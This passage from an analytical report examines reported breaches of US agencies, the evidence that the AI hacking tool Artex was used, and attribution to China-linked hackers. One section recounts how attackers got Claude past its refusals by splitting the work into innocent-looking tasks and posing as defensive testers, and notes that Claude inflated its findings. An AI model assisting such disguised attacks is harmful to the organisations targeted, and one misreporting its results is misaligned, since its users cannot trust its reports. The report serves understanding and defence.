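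Meyers stressed to ABC News that AI tools have not come up with new types of vulnerability. CISA, Switzerland, Italy and Germany made the same point in their alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

If the maker of a popular product has already fixed a flaw, defenders can install the update. But programmers make the same types of mistake in new software, and when an agency has written that software for its own use, no update exists until someone finds the mistake. Constantin says Artex typically bombards its targets with attacks on known flaws that the owners have not patched. The FBI adds that it is especially good at finding weaknesses in secondary systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals, employee applications and ageing services. An unclassified research network might count as secondary at an agency mainly concerned with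 secrets, though nobody has reported that the CIA neglected this one.

*ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reported on 4 December that researchers had found security flaws in Artex. A hacker who runs a flawed console, or a copy with a backdoor, may be giving someone else access to the stolen data. If that happened here, more than one group could have whatever the hackers took from the open-source system.

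### The evidence that hackers used it here

On 24 November the Times reported that hackers using Artex were believed to be behind the breach, citing some of the people familiar with the matter. It did not say who believed this. The sources may have seen the technical evidence themselves, or they may have been passing on what investigators suspected. Bureau of AI says Nextgov similarly reported that Artex "is believed to have been used", but does not specify which of Nextgov's sources said this. The two newsrooms may have spoken to the same people, as they may have for their reports of the breach itself.

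The next day ThreatRoundup noted that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed the use of Artex, and that the entry route and technical traces had not been published.

By 4 December officials were linking Artex to more than one breach, but accounts of the second Times report differ on how sure they were. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) says US officials believe that hackers used it at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Constantin states without qualification that the attacks used Artex. Inquisitr reports that the hackers "likely" used Artex to breach both the CIA and the FBI, and that officials were "quite confident" that hackers with ties to China had entered the open-source system. Officials may be more confident about who the hackers were than about whether they used Artex. Evidence that Artex was used would not by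 itself identify the hackers, since anyone can download it.

Artex sometimes leaves its own name in an attack's traffic or file names, according to the FBI's notice of 5 December. Finding that name in the agencies' logs would be good evidence that the tool was used, though not conclusive. The FBI warns that attackers may change or fake the labels their software sends, so a hacker could remove Artex's name or add it while using a different tool. Other clues, such as rapid automated queries, are weaker because other AI attack tools produce them too.

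A computer that the hackers used would be better evidence, because it might still hold the program and a record of what it did. Constantin reports that SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, gave the Times research based on a server that the hackers appeared to rent. That research is at least a source of evidence outside the government.

Artex is the most famous AI hacking tool, and ABC News noted that people now use its name for all such tools. An official who told a reporter in November that the hackers had used Artex may therefore have meant Artex itself, or only that the attack looked like the work of an AI tool. In its December notice, the FBI gave details to help organisations tell Artex from other AI-enabled attacks, which suggests that some could not already do so.

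The known facts of the breach fit Artex reasonably well, but they would fit several other tools too. Artex was available in time, and the system had to be open to the internet. A noisy attack would help explain how the agencies discovered the breach. It might also explain the "disruption", though this is a guess. If the hackers tried passwords on analysts' accounts as persistently as they did in the ConnectWise campaign, the lockouts would have kept the analysts from signing in.

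The hackers more likely than not used Artex. Sources for two newsrooms linked it to the breach on the first day, and ten days later, with more evidence, officials had not dropped the idea. But it has not been established, although many headlines treated it as fact. Even proof that the hackers used Artex would not show how they got in, because it can try many routes, including passwords that somebody else stole earlier.

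### What people still decide

Someone has to give Artex a target. "You basically put in the target," Meyers told ABC News, and the software does the rest automatically. Microsoft also wrote that Artex can run a test from start to finish with little human involvement. The public reports don't reveal whether the hackers wanted the CIA's open-source system in particular or gave Artex a long list of US government addresses and waited to see which ones it could break into. If they used a list, they might not have known what they had entered until they looked around.

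People also choose the model and decide whether to continue when an attack becomes risky. In the ConnectWise case, they apparently did more than start the attack. Huntress' evidence was consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent, but Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes the activity as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". Attackers have used scripts for decades, so some of the speed that people credit to AI may come from scripts.

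The best-documented comparison is a campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, exactly a year before the FBI's alert.

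The group had built its own system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. To get past Claude's training to refuse such work, the hackers split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a security company on a defensive test. Artex users can tell a model much the same story, and Artex's original purpose makes that story more believable.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. They approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and the final choice of what data to take. If the breach of the open-source system followed the same pattern, a person reviewed what the agents had found and decided what to copy.

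That person would have had reason to check the agents' work, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The second mistake would be especially easy to make in an open-source intelligence system, where most of the information is public but stored on a spy agency's computers.

Outside specialists could not check much of Anthropic's account. Several complained that the company had published no technical traces of the attack, and some doubted that the AI had done so much by itself. Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Like the correction to the FBI's ConnectWise figure, this made the attack seem less dramatic.

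The 2025 hackers depended on a single company's model, which Anthropic ran on its own servers, so Anthropic could see their requests, and it closed their accounts. An Artex user who loses access to one model can connect another. People can also download some DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models and run them on their own machines, where no AI company can see their requests or cut off their access.

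## Who was responsible, and were other agencies hit by the same hackers?

US officials think hackers linked to China most likely broke into the open-source system. They have told reporters this only anonymously, and by 4 December no agency had publicly accused anyone. The officials also suspect China-linked hackers of that month's breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. A breach at the Treasury Department became public on the same day as the one at the spy agencies, but nobody has publicly tied it to the same hackers.

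### How the officials' view changed

On 24 November, investigators did not know who was responsible, according to the Times report in The Straits Times. Two people said some initial signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China might be behind the breach. The report did not describe any other signs.

By 4 December officials leaned more firmly towards China, though accounts of the second Times report differ on how firmly. IANS quotes the newspaper as calling them "more confident". Inquisitr writes that they were quite confident, which may be a paraphrase by a newsroom that uses AI tools. Someone can become more confident in a theory without being quite confident in it, for example by going from thinking it 30% likely to thinking it 55% likely.

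IANS also writes that China-linked hackers "most likely" carried out the breaches. ODNI's standards for written intelligence analysis define "likely" as a 55 to 80% probability, but officials talking to a reporter may not be using that scale. "Most likely" can also mean only that China is a more probable culprit than any other suspect. That would be true if the probability were 40% for China and 20% each for Russia, North Korea and criminal gangs.

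Inquisitr reports that officials were more certain about who breached the open-source system than about who breached the FBI database. For the database, they and outside experts said only that China-linked hackers were the likely attackers. IANS does not make this distinction. Inquisitr also cites a New York Post article saying that officials grew more confident as they investigated the breaches, so they may have found evidence they did not have in November.

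### What "China-linked" covers

The officials described the hackers only as affiliated with China, according to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026). They did not say whether the hackers work for the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency), the military, or one of the private contractors that both hire.

"China-linked" could describe almost any degree of government involvement in an attack. In a 2012 paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Jason Healey set out ten, ranging from attacks that a government tries to stop, through attacks that it ignores or encourages, to attacks by its own staff.

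Contractors make it especially hard to tell whether the state ordered a hack. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, along with two police officers and two other hackers. Prosecutors said i-Soon sometimes hacked on instructions from Chinese security agencies, and at other times hacked on its own initiative and then looked for an agency to buy what it had stolen. Its price was roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. If a company like this broke into the CIA's open-source system hoping to sell what it found, Chinese intelligence might have obtained the files without ordering the attack.

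Some hackers work for a government and also steal for themselves. The US Secret Service said in 2022 that APT41, a Chinese group known for both, had stolen at least $20 million in American pandemic relief money. It was unclear whether anyone in the Chinese government had approved the theft.

Political Wire's headline, "China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies", therefore goes well beyond what the officials told the Times. Accounts also describe the same groups differently. Microsoft has reported several users of Artex with ties to China. YAC News calls them Chinese state groups, Constantin calls them state-aligned, and IANS calls one of them a China-linked cluster.

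### Why Artex is weak evidence

According to YAC News, a small outlet, the officials relied on three kinds of evidence: the use of Artex, other forensic details from the intrusions, and the choice of targets. The other accounts do not describe the evidence this way. According to Inquisitr, the New York Post called the use of Artex in all three breaches a major sign of Chinese involvement.

A Chinese engineer wrote Artex, its original interface is in Chinese, and Chinese spies use it. But it was free to download for more than two months, and YAC News reports that Microsoft has linked six groups to it: two Chinese state groups, two from North Korea, and two criminal gangs, one of them based in Cambodia.

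An invented example shows how much a clue like this matters. Imagine 200 break-ins at US agencies, half by Chinese spies and half by other people. If the Chinese spies use Artex in 30% of their break-ins and the others use it in 10%, Chinese spies are responsible for 30 of the 40 break-ins with Artex. Finding Artex would then raise the probability that Chinese spies were responsible from 50% to 75%. If the tool became more popular and the others used it in 25% of their break-ins, finding it would raise the probability to only about 55%.

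The clue therefore loses value as more people adopt the tool. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the Times that when a better tool appears, China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it", Constantin reports. Cary added that their long list of targets includes well-defended government agencies. These are general observations that do not depend on knowledge of this breach. The remark about early adoption would have been stronger evidence in August, when Artex was a few weeks old, than in November, when North Korean hackers and criminals had it too.

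On 25 November, the day after the spy agencies' breach became public, Microsoft named Salt Typhoon as a user of Artex, according to IANS. Nobody has reported that Salt Typhoon entered the open-source system. It is the best-known of the Chinese users of Artex that Microsoft has identified. Two years ago, the US government blamed the group for a long intrusion into American phone networks, which threatened systems the FBI uses for wiretaps.

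The closest parallel is a campaign that the security company CrowdStrike described in October in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). A group that CrowdStrike links to China used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial language model against targets that included foreign ministries on several continents and defence companies and think tanks in the United States. At least one China-linked group was therefore already using Artex for political spying before the breach.

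The group targeted over 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The true number of organisations breached may be higher, since investigators cannot see inside every target's network.

### The rented server

The most specific evidence from outside the government is SpyCloud's research on a server that the hackers appeared to be renting. YAC News reports that the company found activity on the server during working hours in China. SpyCloud seems highly confident in its conclusion, judging by Constantin's account.

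Working hours can help narrow a list of suspects. Nine to six in Beijing is 4 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Moscow and 4:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. in Tehran. Few offices in either city keep such hours, so the finding makes Russian and Iranian spies less likely suspects. It also makes Americans less likely, unless they were working overnight.

The timing does much less to rule out the other known users of Artex. The same nine hours run from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. in North Korea and from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Cambodia, so a North Korean spy or a Cambodian gang working ordinary hours would show almost the same pattern as Chinese hackers. So would anyone working those hours in Singapore or Taiwan, which share China's time zone.

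Most Chinese offices close for the first week of October, so a server that was inactive for exactly that week would be stronger evidence of operators in China than one that was busy at ten in the morning. The accounts of SpyCloud's research do not mention such a test or identify which of the breaches the server helped to carry out.

AI makes the timing of hackers' activity harder to interpret. An agent can work all night, so analysts may not be able to tell from most of the activity on a server when the person running the agent sleeps. The useful records are those of a person logging in to set a target or look at results, and analysts have to separate them from the agent's automated activity.

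The officials' "other forensic details" could be stronger evidence than any of this. They might include a password or a server that investigators had already connected to a known group. But no description of them is public, and hackers can plant false clues. For example, the hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics copied features of North Korean malware into their own. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

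### Did the hackers choose these targets?

The choice of targets makes a spy agency more likely than a criminal gang, but it is weaker evidence of which country was responsible. A Chinese intelligence service would plausibly want to see what the CIA is researching, and after Salt Typhoon's interest in wiretaps, Chinese hackers in an FBI database would be unsurprising. But many other governments would like the same access.

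The hackers may not have chosen their targets deliberately. According to IANS, the Times found it unclear whether the activity went beyond the opportunistic probing of past campaigns. If the hackers entered wherever they could, the list of victims shows which networks were weak but does little to identify the hackers.

Officials and researchers told the Times that so many successful break-ins at once was unusual for Chinese operators, YAC News reports, which raises some doubt about the officials' theory. One explanation is that AI has changed what those operators can do. Officials told the Times that it most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Another possibility is that someone else carried out some of the break-ins.

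Accounts of the Times report quote no named official who supports the attribution to China and no named expert who disputes it. The public evidence makes China the leading suspect, but it would not be enough to persuade a skeptic, because the case depends on forensic details that only the investigators have seen.

### China's reply

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposes spreading disinformation for political purposes and using cybersecurity "to smear China". He also called for countries to work together on new rules for AI and cybersecurity, according to IANS. The embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters and had posted nothing about the matter on its website by the evening of 4 December.

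China's reply does little to show who was responsible. The country routinely denies such accusations, so it would probably have issued much the same statement whether or not its hackers were involved.

### Has the United States formally accused anyone?

It had not done so by 4 December. The Times got no comment from the CIA and no reply from the FBI or the Agriculture Department. In its 30 November alert about Artex, CISA did not attribute the attacks to any country. None of the accounts of the breach mentions sanctions or criminal charges over it.

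In August, three months earlier, the government had made a formal accusation against Chinese hackers. The Justice Department described two hacking platforms run by a Chinese company and said the company's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and its military, according to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026). YAC News identifies the company as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology and says the department dated the company's work to at least 2018.

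That accusation included a company name, dates and a list of clients, none of which has been made public for the November breach. But part of it was wrong, and the department soon corrected its announcement to say that the company's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them. The embassy's complaints in August were worded similarly to Liu's, and mistakes like this make such complaints easier to believe.

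Ten days without an accusation does not suggest that officials doubt their theory, because the government can take months to blame anyone publicly. When Microsoft revealed attacks on its Exchange email software in March 2021, the United States and its allies took until July to blame hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The government moved faster in January 2025, when it imposed sanctions on a Shanghai hacker less than three weeks after the Treasury Department told the Senate about a breach.

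The US government sometimes chooses not to blame anyone formally for a breach. The Obama administration did not formally accuse China of the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, although its own director of national intelligence had called China the leading suspect. One reason was that the United States does the same kind of spying. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, said he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records without hesitation.

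President Trump has made a similar point. "We spy on China; they spy on us," he told Fox News shortly before his November summit with Xi Jinping, China's president, IANS reports. He said this before the news of the breach, but it suggests he may not be eager to punish China for reading the CIA's unclassified files, particularly just after a summit.

### The FBI's crime database

The National Crime Information Center is a database that police across the United States use to check whether someone is wanted or missing. Greig (2026) notes in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* that it contains outstanding warrants and other information that would be valuable to criminals. A fugitive could find out whether the police were looking for him. A foreign intelligence service could check the names of its own agents, though it would learn more from the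 FBI's counter-intelligence files, which are kept elsewhere.

Sources told CNN and the AP that the attack took place on Thursday 19 November. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) reports that the AP's source called it an "apparent hack". Greig still wrote "if confirmed" on 23 November.

The FBI has not publicly confirmed the reported hack of its crime information database. Its director, Kash Patel, declined to give details on 24 November because the investigation was still active (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*). But President Trump said he had been briefed and that it was "not good", and Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the bureau had "an incident". Their comments leave little doubt that something happened, though neither man described what the hackers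 reached.

Trump also suggested that the public might now see investigative files about him. This seems unlikely because the database is an index of people and stolen property that officers consult during traffic stops, and the FBI keeps its case files in a separate system.

On 21 November it was unclear who was behind the FBI breach, according to *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026). By 4 December, officials and outside experts thought China-linked hackers using Artex were probably responsible. Of the other incidents in November, the FBI breach has the closest reported connection to the breach of the open-source system.

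It was the FBI's second breach in three months, but different hackers almost certainly carried out the first. In September a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into the bureau's jobs website and allegedly stole information about every FBI employee, Greig reports. Police have since arrested several people. A headline about "the FBI hack" could refer to either breach.

### The Agriculture Department

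On 20 November the Agriculture Department acknowledged that the applications it uses to pay farmers were down because of a cyber threat, according to YAC News. This is a clearer public statement than the FBI or the CIA has made, but it leaves open whether hackers got in, since the department may have taken the applications offline as a precaution.

Officials who spoke to the Times treated the incident as a real intrusion and named China-linked hackers as the most likely culprits. Constantin more cautiously reports that some officials and experts said China-linked hackers using Artex had likely hit the department.

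A farm payment system is an unusual target for spies, while an ordinary criminal could try to redirect the payments or demand a ransom to restore them. But the security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that the Chinese group APT41 had entered the networks of at least six US state governments, in some cases through an application for tracking livestock diseases. APT41 also has a history of stealing relief money, so even a China-linked attack on farm payments could have been theft rather than an intelligence operation.

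The hackers may also have been looking for a way into the rest of the department. Nobody has reported that they stole money or demanded a ransom.

### The Treasury's financial crimes unit

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. On the evening of Tuesday 24 November, hours after the news about the spy agencies, it posted a notice on the website where banks file those reports. FinCEN wrote that an incident had "resulted in unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems", according to Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*.

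This is the best-confirmed breach of the four, because an agency announced it under its own name in words that can only mean someone got in. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion* that FinCEN also took some systems offline as a precaution. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that FinCEN extended filing deadlines for the affected banks but did not disclose what information the hackers might have seen.

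A spokesperson told Greig that investigators had no evidence of a breach of the two most sensitive databases. One contains the banks' reports, which can name innocent people who do not know their bank has reported them. The other lists the real owners of companies. A blackmailer could use either database, and the reports could show money launderers which of their transfers a bank had noticed.

The connection to the other breaches is weak. No hackers have claimed the attack, and accounts of the 4 December Times report do not list FinCEN among the agencies that officials believe China-linked hackers entered. Greig points out that the United States accused Chinese state-backed groups of breaching the Treasury in 2024 and 2025. Those accusations make the groups reasonable suspects but are not evidence that they carried out this attack.

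CISA is helping with the investigation, and FinCEN could be one of the unnamed civilian agencies in its alert about Artex.

### One group or several?

Even if officials are right that China-linked hackers breached the open-source system, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, the public evidence does not show whether one team was responsible or three.

The shared tool and the short time between the reports both suggest a single campaign. Artex would let a small team attack several agencies at once. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the FBI issued its warning about Artex on 13 November, and security staff across the government presumably then began searching their logs for signs of it. In the same week, they may have found intrusions that had begun weeks apart. Only the FBI attack has a reported date, and that could be the day the bureau noticed it.

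Hackers from the same country do not necessarily work together. In 2016 CrowdStrike found two Russian intelligence groups in the Democratic National Committee's network at the same time and saw no sign that either knew about the other. Chinese contractors compete for the same customers, so two of them could easily attack the same government in the same month.

To show that one group was responsible, investigators would look for something that the intrusions share and other Artex users lack, such as a server or a stolen key. SpyCloud's server might be an example if the hackers used it against more than one agency.

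Inquisitr, citing The Independent, mentions other recent incidents at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security but gives no details. Governments other than China also have reason to break into American networks. Nextgov has reported that officials suspect Iran in a series of cyberattacks on military targets.

### The outages were a separate problem

The breaches became public during a series of technical failures, none of which has been publicly linked to hackers. Officials said the failure of the NSA's classified network, for example, was not caused by a cyberattack.

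Starks probably made a mistake when he counted the NSA among the agencies with recent "intrusions" in his CyberScoop report on the open-source system. The NSA's name in that sentence links to another CyberScoop article whose web address mentions resilience and outages, not a hack. CyberScoop had also reported a growing consensus that the outages came from rushed efforts to patch flaws AI had discovered, and said officials did not directly blame cyberattacks.

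The Agriculture Department's payment applications and some of FinCEN's systems also went down that month because staff switched them off in response to a suspected or confirmed attack.
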